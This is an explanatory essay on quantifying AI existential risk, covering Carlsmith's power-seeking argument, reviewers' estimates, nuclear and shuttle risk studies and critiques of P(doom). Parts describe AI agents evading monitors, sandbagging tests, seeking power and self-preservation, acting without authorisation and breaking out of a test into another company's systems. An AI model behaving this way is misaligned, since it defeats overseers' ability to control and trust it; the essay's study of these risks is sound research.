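| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 31% |
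| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Carlsmith's doubt about the second premise comes mainly from the possibility that collections of specialised systems could do most of the work without any of them being an APS system. On the third, he expects perfect alignment to be very difficult, because developers select systems by their behaviour and do not directly control their goals. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it encounters, and he found the difficulty of achieving that much harder to judge.

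The fourth and fifth premises depend on how people respond. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to give warning, and companies have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. But many developers will have access to the technology, and the least careful may determine how fast the others move. A trillion dollars of damage would also fall far short of ending human control. It is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and one sixteenth of one estimate of what Covid-19 cost the United States.

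In the online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a reader objected that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which seemed far too high. The last column of the table breaks down the 95%. The largest part, 35 percentage points, is the chance that nobody can build such systems by 2070, and only 8 points depend on people regaining control after enormous damage. Someone who finds 95% too high can therefore ask which of these entries is too large.

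In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He did not specify in his note which premises had changed, but small changes to several of them would be enough. Raising both 65% figures to 74%, the 80% to 91% and both 40% figures to 46% would double the result to 10%.

### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked other researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects their answers. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, and Carlsmith discussed their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table compares his figures with the superforecasters' medians and with those of three reviewers: the forecaster Eli Lifland, the AI researcher Leopold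 Aschenbrenner and the philosopher David Thorstad.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Lifland | Aschenbrenner | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 65% | 25% | 75% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% | 75% | 40% | 0.1% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 65% | 30% |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 40% | 5% | 80% | 20% | 0.5% |
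| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% | 50% | 98% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

Thorstad's total is the lowest of the 12 published. The highest, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more than 77%, almost four million times Thorstad's. The median of the 12 totals is just under 3% and the mean is about 17%.

Thorstad's total is about 230,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and the third and fifth premises alone account for a factor of 32,000. He doubted that advanced systems would tend to seek power at all, and that humanity's loss of power would be permanent. The same two premises account for the most variation in the totals of the eight other reviewers who answered every question, about a quarter each on a logarithmic scale. The first premise accounts for a fifth, and the premise about incentives for less than 2%.

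The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplying their medians gives a 10% chance of reaching trillion-dollar damage, close to Carlsmith's 13.5%. They differed much more on what would follow, thinking it eight times less likely that the damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power. They and Carlsmith therefore disagree mostly about whether governments and companies would regain control after AI systems cause a very costly failure. They also disagree about the last premise, but Carlsmith regards that as largely a question of ethics, on which a forecasting record carries little weight.

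Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly in response. The written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on such distant events. Their answers were also not entirely consistent. They gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be possible by 2070 but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by then, and Carlsmith doubted that the difference in definitions could justify such a large gap.

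The reviewers and superforecasters answered between 2021 and 2023, and their answers to the first premise are probably the most outdated. An analyst who now considers such systems practically certain by 2070 can replace the first figure with 100%. Carlsmith's original total then rises from 5% to 8%, and Aschenbrenner's from 0.5% to 2%. The total for one reviewer, who gave the first premise only 10%, rises from 2% to 17%. These corrections are rough, because the answers to the later premises may also change if the systems arrive sooner than the reviewers expected and leave less time to make them safe.

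### Do long chains push the estimate down?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the error described earlier, in which slight underestimates compound along a chain of steps. Carlsmith accepts that his method is vulnerable to this error, and adds that people may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability.

The superforecasters' direct estimate of the overall risk was 1%, while their medians for the six premises multiply to only 0.2%. This gap may not be evidence of the fallacy, because multiplying medians across a group can mislead in either direction. The 12 reviewers' medians, for example, multiply to about 10%, more than three times the median of their own totals. Most of the reviewers strongly doubted at least one premise, but they doubted different ones, so the median for each premise stayed fairly high.

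A better test compares the product of each person's answers with the same person's direct estimate. Most of the reviewers' totals match their products, so the totals were probably not separate judgements. The clearest exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress. His six answers multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. He was worried about the fallacy, but he also gave some weight to the views of people more pessimistic than himself, so the long chain may explain only part of the difference.

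On this evidence, the fallacy might lower an estimate by a third, or perhaps by a factor of five. That is enough to matter for a decision, but it can explain little of the disagreement between estimates that differ by a factor of millions. A chain of six premises also does not have to produce a low estimate, since Lifland reached 30% with the same six.

Carlsmith's main reply is that using fewer steps has its own bias, because someone who judges the conclusion directly may overlook how many separate things must happen first. He added an appendix with shorter versions of the argument, some worded as the chance that things go well, and kept his probabilities consistent across them. He says this does little to remove the bias from using six premises, because he was already used to thinking in those terms.

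The opposite complaint is that the chain leaves out other routes to disaster. Carlsmith agrees, and describes his estimate as a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system that falls short of his definition might still seek power. He would add one or two percentage points for such cases, though he calls this adjustment unprincipled. Lifland, who considered AI-related existential catastrophes of every kind, added 5–10 points to his 30% estimate.

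Soares makes a more fundamental objection. He thinks the argument should treat catastrophe as the default, because survival requires a long list of things to go right. With six conditions, each having an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the risk of catastrophe is 74% if survival requires all six and 26% if catastrophe requires all six. The choice of structure can therefore matter more than moderate changes to the probabilities. Soares's structure suits a world in which many developers can each cause a catastrophe and nobody corrects mistakes in time. It would exaggerate the danger if people can survive with partial solutions, as they have with earlier threats.

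### A model that users can adjust

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project turned Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model with roughly 150 components. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes the model's three main parts. The first multiplies the probabilities of the six premises. The second contains "outside view" arguments, which judge the risk by comparison with similar cases instead of tracing causes. The third combines the first two.

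Users first choose a time frame and set a slider for each premise. They can display the reviewers' answers next to their own and decide how much weight to give each person. For the outside view, they judge how strongly some general considerations point toward catastrophe. One is that humans displaced many other species, which suggests that more capable agents could displace humans. Others are the poor records of past predictions of doom and of forecasts about new technology. Finally, users set the weight of the detailed argument relative to the outside view. In a simple weighted average, someone who gets 5% from the argument and 1% from the outside view, and gives the argument three times as much weight, gets 4% overall.

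The model can also replace each single answer with a distribution as wide as the disagreement among the reviewers. Starting from Carlsmith's answers, widening these distributions lowers the median risk from 5% to about 0.75% but barely changes the mean. The same effect produced the low figure in the essay on synthetic forecasts discussed earlier. The MTAIR team shows that the drop in the median depends on how the model is framed. If the model instead assumes that survival requires solving six problems, more uncertainty lowers the median chance of survival and so raises the median risk. Because greater uncertainty about the inputs can move the median in either direction, the team uses the mean for decisions.

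The model's distributions are less reliable than its arithmetic. With the reviewers' answers as inputs, it gives a 10% chance that an expert would put the risk above 15%, yet three of the 12 reviewers did. One likely reason is that the model treats the premises as independent, as the essay's synthetic forecasts did.

Participants in a workshop on the model found some premises hard to apply. Trillion-dollar damage is an odd intermediate step if an AI system gains power quietly, through legitimate business or persuasion. The third premise also does not specify whether well-behaved APS systems would exist alongside the dangerous ones and help contain them, which makes the next two premises difficult to judge.

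The MTAIR team hopes models like this one will help opponents cooperate. It cites a dispute over old oil platforms off California, in which 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan after using a shared model. But those organisations were choosing among ways to deal with existing platforms, while the MTAIR model estimates one probability from opinions about systems that do not exist yet. Its users can find exactly where they disagree, but they need evidence from outside the model to resolve the disagreement.

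### Scoring the conditions for loss of control

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, look for such evidence in the behaviour of current AI models. They borrow from criminology the idea that harmful behaviour requires a motive, the ability to act on it and weak control. They therefore score each AI model on three factors, using 29 tasks that cover 13 narrower traits:

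- Misaligned motive includes self-preservation, power-seeking and sycophancy, which means seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety.
- Harmful capability includes working for long periods without human help and carrying out cyberattacks.
- Monitoring evasion includes deception, sabotage and deliberately doing badly on tests.

Each factor gets a score between 0 and 1, and multiplying the three gives the loss-of-control score. A model with scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4 would get 0.096. Multiplication fits the idea that all three conditions are necessary, since a model that scores zero on any factor scores zero overall. The 13 models tested scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

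To test whether the score predicts anything, Huang and colleagues built 20 simulated scenarios with 20 variations each. In one scenario, an AI agent is short of computer memory and can free some by shutting down another agent's work. A run counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the forbidden aim and a second AI model monitoring it did not notice.

Models with higher scores failed more often. Across the 13 models, the correlation between score and average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. With so few models, a standard calculation gives a 95% range of about 0.54 to 0.95. When the researchers compared models scenario by scenario, using only the traits relevant to each scenario, the correlation was 0.57, which means the score accounts for about a third of the variation in failure rates. Some of the remaining variation is chance, because a failure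 rate measured on 20 runs can easily be off by ten percentage points.

This is better evidence than more opinions would be, but it concerns something much milder than a catastrophe. In the examples Huang and colleagues print, the instructions push the agent toward the forbidden aim, so the failures show that a model will pursue a harmful aim under pressure and can get past a monitor, but not that it would adopt such an aim by itself. The researchers also designed the score and the scenarios around the same traits, so a test on scenarios written by someone else would be more convincing. The strongest models they tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are no longer the most capable.

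The score is not a probability either, so a score of 0.17 does not mean a 17% chance of losing control, and a model that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as dangerous. Even the failure rates can't be converted into a yearly risk without knowing how often agents in real use meet situations like these and how likely an unnoticed failure is to grow into a disaster, and nobody has measured either.

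The method is more useful for comparing safeguards. One model failed in 32% of the simulated cases. Extra training aimed at its worst motives lowered the failure rate to 25% with little loss of general ability, and telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect lowered it further to 22%. If real failures fell in the same proportion and nothing else changed, the risk from them would fall by almost a third, whatever its original level.

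### Catastrophe and permanent loss

The last steps of the chain, on which Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most, are also the furthest from being tested. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines these steps without assigning probabilities. It distinguishes three outcomes: the death of every human, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The third could happen while people remain alive and prosperous.

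Their main point is that a catastrophe, however large, is not yet any of these outcomes. A failure must first have serious effects, spread widely and defeat every attempt to intervene. Once it has become a global disaster, survivors must also fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. Each step needs its own evidence. For example, a test in which an AI agent escapes a monitor bears on the early steps but provides almost no information about whether scattered populations could recover.

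Carlsmith's fifth premise combines two of these questions, how far the damage spreads and whether the loss is permanent. Splitting it could clarify the superforecasters' 5% estimate. They might see a 10% chance that people lose power worldwide and a 50% chance that they would then never regain it, or a 50% chance of the first and a 10% chance of the second. Research on containing failures would do more to settle the disagreement with Carlsmith in the first case, and research on recovery would do more in the second.

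Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a gradual route, in which people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. This could happen without meeting Carlsmith's fourth premise, because it doesn't have to cause a trillion dollars of damage. It is also harder to divide into events that can be assigned probabilities, because people don't lose control at any single handover.

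### Near misses as evidence

Nuclear engineers also have to estimate the risk of rare disasters. Jackson and colleagues describe how these engineers use event trees to estimate how often a reactor's core will be damaged. Engineers can check such a tree without waiting for an accident by studying events in which some barriers failed and the rest held.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor loses outside power once in ten years, that its backup generators then fail one time in 100, and that the last emergency pump fails one time in 1,000. The tree gives one damaged core in a million years of operation. In 1,000 years of operation across many reactors, engineers should expect about one generator failure during a power cut. If they have seen three, and the estimate for the pump is right, the risk is nearer three in a million. Three failures are weak evidence, since chance alone would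 produce at least that many about 8% of the time. But engineers would have this evidence after 1,000 reactor-years, when they would still be very unlikely to have seen a damaged core.

In 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases in which AI agents acted without authorisation, including the July attack described in the previous section. Analysts could treat these cases as near misses and use them to estimate how often agents exceed their instructions, how often they get past containment barriers, and how long people take to notice. These estimates would be better evidence about the early steps of a loss of control than simulations, because the incidents happened outside a staged scenario or spread beyond it.

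To estimate the risk of catastrophe from incidents, an analyst needs to know the chance that an incident of this kind becomes a catastrophe. Engineers can measure a pump's failure rate by testing it thousands of times, but nobody has tested whether society can regain control from a much more capable AI system. If there were ten serious incidents in a year, and each had between a 1 in 10 million and a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the yearly risk would be between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. Counting the incidents more accurately would barely narrow that range.

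Incident counts can also mislead. Last year's incidents may involve AI models that hardly anyone still uses, whereas reactors of one design stay much the same for decades. Companies that look harder for incidents will find more of them and may appear less safe. Analysts also need to know how much the agents were used. If incidents rise from ten in 100 million runs to 15 in 300 million, each run has become half as risky, but there are 50% more incidents, each of which could go badly wrong.

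Much of the disagreement over Carlsmith's argument is about how people would respond to AI failures, and the incidents may be most informative about this. Aschenbrenner expected people to correct failures fairly easily unless AI advanced very suddenly or many systems deceived people together. Soares expected society to respond badly even to clear warnings. The record would support Aschenbrenner if developers published what they changed after each incident and similar failures became rarer per run as agents grew more capable, and it would support Soares if the same failures kept returning after each repair. A falling count would be reassuring only while people can still detect most incidents, because the record leaves out those that agents successfully hide.

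## Checking an assessment and judging whether to trust it

Nuclear engineers can check their event trees against near misses because the world's reactors have run for thousands of years in total. They had far less experience when they finished their first full risk assessment in 1975, but half a century of operation has since tested part of it.

### The Reactor Safety Study

American regulators had long argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. In 1966 experts recognised that the molten core of a large reactor could break through those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that severe accidents were possible but very unlikely, which required probabilities. One adviser wondered whether anyone should dare to attempt a study to estimate those probabilities before knowing how to do it.

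Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led the work, which became known by its report number, WASH-1400. His team modelled two American reactors and estimated that the core of such a reactor would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, and that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. For 100 reactors, the team put the chance of an accident that quickly killed at least 1,000 people at about 1 in a million a year, and the executive summary compared this with the chance that a meteor would do the same. The team thought its probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

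The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioned a 1978 review led by the physicist Harold Lewis. His group approved of the method but could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. It judged the error bounds "greatly understated", partly because data were scarce and partly because the assessment team had no good way to model how one cause could disable several safety systems. This had happened in 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, when a worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to material around electrical cables, and the fire disabled many safety systems at once.

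Lewis's group also criticised the executive summary, which gave readers a more confident picture than the main report. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the estimate of overall risk reliable.

Ten weeks later, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A stuck valve let cooling water escape, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human mistakes contributed more to the risk. The team had identified the right dangers, even though its estimate of the total risk was in doubt. Interest in the method revived, and the NRC published a new assessment of five plants in 1990. In 1995 it adopted a policy of using probabilistic risk assessment more widely in regulation.

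The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so an estimate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years implies one meltdown so far. There have been five, with one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one in 4,000 reactor-years, at the top of the range that Rasmussen's team gave. The comparison is a little unfair, because the team studied only American designs and a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. American reactors have had one meltdown in about 5,000 reactor-years. If the estimate were right, the chance of at least one in that time would be 22%. The estimate was probably too low, but by less than a factor of ten.

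The same record is almost no help in checking the 1-in-a-million figure for 1,000 deaths. Even if the true risk were a thousand times higher, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no such accident in fifty years.

### The Space Shuttle

After the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely they had thought a flight was to end in disaster. Working engineers tended to say about 1 in 100, while managers said 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 274 years and expected to lose only one.

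The managers also ignored the record of similar rockets when they set their figure. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that great care might bring this down to 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA eventually flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two crews. The chance of losing at least two was 39% by the engineers' estimate and about one in a million by the managers'.

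NASA had also misread its near misses. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Once it burned a third of the way through a seal, which managers described as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant that nobody fully understood the seals. An AI company could make the same mistake if an agent got past two of three barriers and the company took that as proof that the third one works.

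In both cases, the official estimates understated the uncertainty, and the most confident statements came from people who weren't closely involved in the analysis. The reactor study was particularly weak in its treatment of shared causes of failure, as are most AI risk models. But these two cases are famous partly because disasters followed. Assessments that exaggerated a danger attract less attention, so the cases don't prove that official estimates are usually too low.

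### What can be tested in an AI assessment

An insurer can check a flood risk model against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues explain that nobody can fully validate a model of AI catastrophe without the catastrophes it is meant to help prevent. Their September 2026 workshop paper proposes several partial checks instead.

One way to check an assessment is to test the early steps of its scenario. Suppose two models of the software developer's risk differ by a factor of 100. The higher one implies that criminals will get past the safeguards 20 times in the next three months, and the lower one implies five times. That accounts for a factor of four, and the remaining factor of 25 comes from the chance that a breach leads to a catastrophe. If the developer then counts eight breaches, and breaches happen independently, that count is 50 times as likely under the lower model. This is strong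 evidence about how often breaches happen, but it doesn't reduce the disagreement about how likely a breach is to lead to a catastrophe.

Smaller harms can provide a similar test, because they may happen often enough to show whether forecasts are any good. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast losses ranging from a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. But to draw conclusions about a billion deaths from smaller losses, an analyst must still assume how quickly disasters become rarer as they grow.

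Backtesting means running a model with only the information available at some past date and comparing the result with what happened next. Jackson and colleagues warn that sources often disagree about the number and cost of past attacks. If one database lists 60 successful attacks in a year and another lists 240, a prediction of 128 is within a factor of about two of both. Databases of software flaws also rarely record whether AI played a part, even when other sources show that it did. Analysts who already know the outcome can also unintentionally adjust the model until it fits.

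Predicting the result of an experiment avoids that problem. Before researchers run a trial to measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers, the risk analysts can write down the result their risk model implies. They should compare this prediction with the trial's result before adding that result to the risk model, because they can't use the same result to test the model once it is an input.

A second team can also repeat the analysis without seeing the first team's work. Two estimates of pandemic risk from influenza research conflicted, and a reader who saw only one could not have guessed how much the result depended on the analyst. An analyst's personal motives can also affect the result. Beard and colleagues describe a researcher on nuclear war who openly selected his evidence to avoid seeming alarmist.

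Language models would be an inexpensive second team of estimators, but Jackson and colleagues point out that using them is circular, because they belong to the same class of systems as those being assessed. More capable models may also detect that they are part of a risk assessment and answer differently.

Jackson and colleagues think that agreement between rival models on which safeguard helps most can matter more for decisions than an accurate total. This agreement is reassuring only if the models don't have the same gaps, such as the missing theft route in the blackout example. Weather forecasters combine rival models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Analysts can't do this for AI catastrophe as a whole, but they could do it for the early steps.

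### Keeping track of assumptions

A model can also become wrong after it has passed every check. Jackson and colleagues recommend a log that lists each assumption with its evidence and the analysts' confidence in it. This invented log covers part of the blackout model:

| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | Reason to revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people start attacks | Past cases | Low since July 2026 | AI agents attack a company without instructions |
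| Monitoring misses half of intruders | Tests on last year's model | Medium | The developer releases a more capable model |
| Operators restore power in time in 80% of cases | One exercise by a grid company | Low | A real outage lasts longer than the exercise predicted |

The last column matters most. The workshop participants did not agree on how often to update a model, but most thought new evidence should prompt a revision regardless of the schedule. Someone also has to watch for that evidence, which may be in incident reports or in a developer's private records of how customers use its AI model.

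Someone other than the people who keep the log should also check it. Some participants wanted developers to build the basic risk model and outside evaluators to challenge it with their own information. Jackson and colleagues add that an organisation should not audit a developer that also buys its services, and suggest studying whether assigning evaluators at random would reduce conflicts of interest.

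Publishing everything could help attackers, so participants favoured releasing general findings to the public and the details to trusted technical bodies. They also wanted legal protection for companies that report a danger before they have a remedy. There is a precedent in aviation, where NASA runs a confidential reporting system that began because companies were reluctant to give safety data directly to their regulator.

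### Are estimates of extinction too unreliable to use?

Some critics think no amount of checking would make an estimate of the risk of human extinction fit for policy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024). They start from the liberal principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster who wants to justify a burdensome restriction must therefore be able to persuade a sceptic, and Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to do so.

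The forecaster could use induction, which means reasoning from past cases. A car insurer does this with the accident records of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. People have proposed comparing extinction caused by AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

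A risk estimate can also come from a reliable theory. Astronomers have never recorded a globally catastrophic asteroid impact, but they can estimate the risk of one because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects size with frequency and damage. AI risk depends on technical progress and government, and there is no comparable theory of either. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a similar contrast with Covid-19. Epidemiologists put hospital data into models that they could test against actual deaths, but no model connects a laboratory finding about deceptive AI to a "15% chance of extinction".

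That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, with no quantitative models behind it.

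They think a good record on other questions would not help much, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes exaggerated small probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer separate sets of questions, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell them apart with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

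Those figures overstate the difficulty. They are so large partly because the forecasters answer different questions, most of them about fairly common events. A standard calculation gives about 100,000 questions under either rule if both forecasters answer the same ones, and about 1,000 if every question also concerns an event with a chance below 1%. Testing people on small probabilities is therefore possible. The harder problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor also raise, is that skill at forecasting ordinary rare events may not carry over to extinction.

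Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, so a forecaster with a wide range of estimates has a reason to report a number near the top. This last point is weaker than the others because, as they note, the score rewards reporting the mean of the range, and the mean is the right figure for a bet. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions.

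When they republished the essay in AI as Normal Technology in 2026, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they said the newer estimates were no more rigorous. They did not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and they support forecasts of nearer and more measurable effects of AI. Narayanan advises a Forecasting Research Institute panel that makes such forecasts.

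### The number that remains when nobody states one

Defenders of forecasting reply that critics also estimate the risk, but in vaguer language. When Narayanan and Kapoor discuss policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", a reader cannot tell whether "negligible" means 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. In one exercise, 23 NATO officers assigned very different numbers to the same everyday phrases about likelihood. But people also interpret numbers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

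Numbers also make it easier to follow how opinion changes. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some newspapers were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecasters' success shows that people can forecast an unusual event. It doesn't show that anyone can forecast extinction, because these forecasters had plenty of evidence from troop movements and diplomatic statements, and the question had an answer within weeks.

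The best reply is that a decision can imply a probability even if no official writes one down. Suppose a safety rule would cost $1 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. The rule would break even at a yearly risk of 0.02%, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk is lower than that.

Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This is a sensible way to find policies that most people can accept, but using it as the only test amounts to assuming the risk is low, because it rules out every precaution that is worthwhile only if the risk is substantial. A reader commented under the original essay that policies should also have to work well if the risk is high. The same reader pointed out that Narayanan and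 Kapoor say restrictions on AI development would probably increase the danger, and asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts are so unreliable.

Their argument is strongest against using one person's estimate of extinction risk to justify an expensive law. It is weaker against estimates of cyberattack risk, for which past cases exist, and against calculations of how high a risk would have to be to change a decision. Analysts can also express uncertainty in other ways, such as the probability bounds described earlier. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) encourages policymakers to ask for more than a single probability.

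### Who benefits from the number

A number can seem authoritative even when the person offering it has something to gain. Harford observes that people make forecasts to attract attention or build a reputation, as well as to help with decisions. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, tried to apply Newton's physics to the economy. His method did not work especially well, but he succeeded by advertising the forecasts that came true.

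In *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz suggests that predictions of doom may be partly a marketing strategy for some people in the industry. She also compares technology executives to bankers before the 2008 financial crisis, because others bear most of the risk from their decisions.

Jackson and colleagues expect developers to face the opposite incentive, strong commercial pressure to make their systems look safe, as NASA's managers did with the shuttle. A company's interest in the answer is therefore a reason to ask for its calculation, but it doesn't show whether the estimate is too high or too low.

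A useful check on any assessment is whether an ability that the analyst assumes in one scenario is also available in the others. In a Breakthrough Journal essay, two long-standing critics of environmental alarm apply this check to the RAND Corporation's 2025 study of how AI might cause human extinction. They say they have no special knowledge of AI but have spent their careers examining claims about catastrophe. According to the essay, RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because too few warheads exist, but considered it plausible that an AI system could secretly manufacture enough powerful greenhouse gases to make the Earth uninhabitable. The critics ask why an AI system that could secretly take over so much industry could not also build more warheads.

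They are less convincing about recent incidents. They attribute the attack on Hugging Face to poor training and containment. They say OpenAI had rewarded cheating it failed to detect, set impossible tasks, switched off its usual safeguards and left the test environment poorly secured. They compare such tests to the test flights of a new aircraft, which are supposed to reveal faults. But this test did not stay within its limits, because the agents broke into another company's systems. Even if they are right about the cause, a risk analyst still needs to know how often companies will make those mistakes with more capable systems.

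### Questions to ask about an estimate

1. What exactly is the event, and by when? "Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains. The Irish Times sets a 30.5% chance that AI kills most of humanity by 2200 beside a 0.38% chance that it causes extinction by 2100. Some of that 80-fold gap comes from the different events and dates.
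2. What does the estimate assume that people will do about the danger? Beard and colleagues generally read estimates as assuming that efforts to reduce a risk continue at their current level. If a warning leads to better safeguards and nothing happens, the warning may still have been right.
3. Where did the number first appear? Beard and colleagues found several works that cite a 2006 working paper for an estimate of existential risk, although its author never published it and no copy is available online.
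4. Is it a calculation or a way of expressing doubt? Inside an AI company, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If it is a calculation, ask for the range and whether the figure is a mean or a median.
5. Which input matters most, and what is the evidence for it? If the answer is one person's judgement, the precision of the other inputs hardly matters.
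6. Could several safeguards fail for the same reason, and has the analyst allowed for the chance that the whole analysis is wrong?
7. Has anyone independent repeated the work, and which of its predictions can be checked within a year?
8. Who produced the estimate, who paid for it, and would they have published a very different answer?
9. Would a number ten times higher or lower change the decision? Harford tells of a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Its planners had not thought seriously about whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles, so even a perfect forecast would not have told them what to build.
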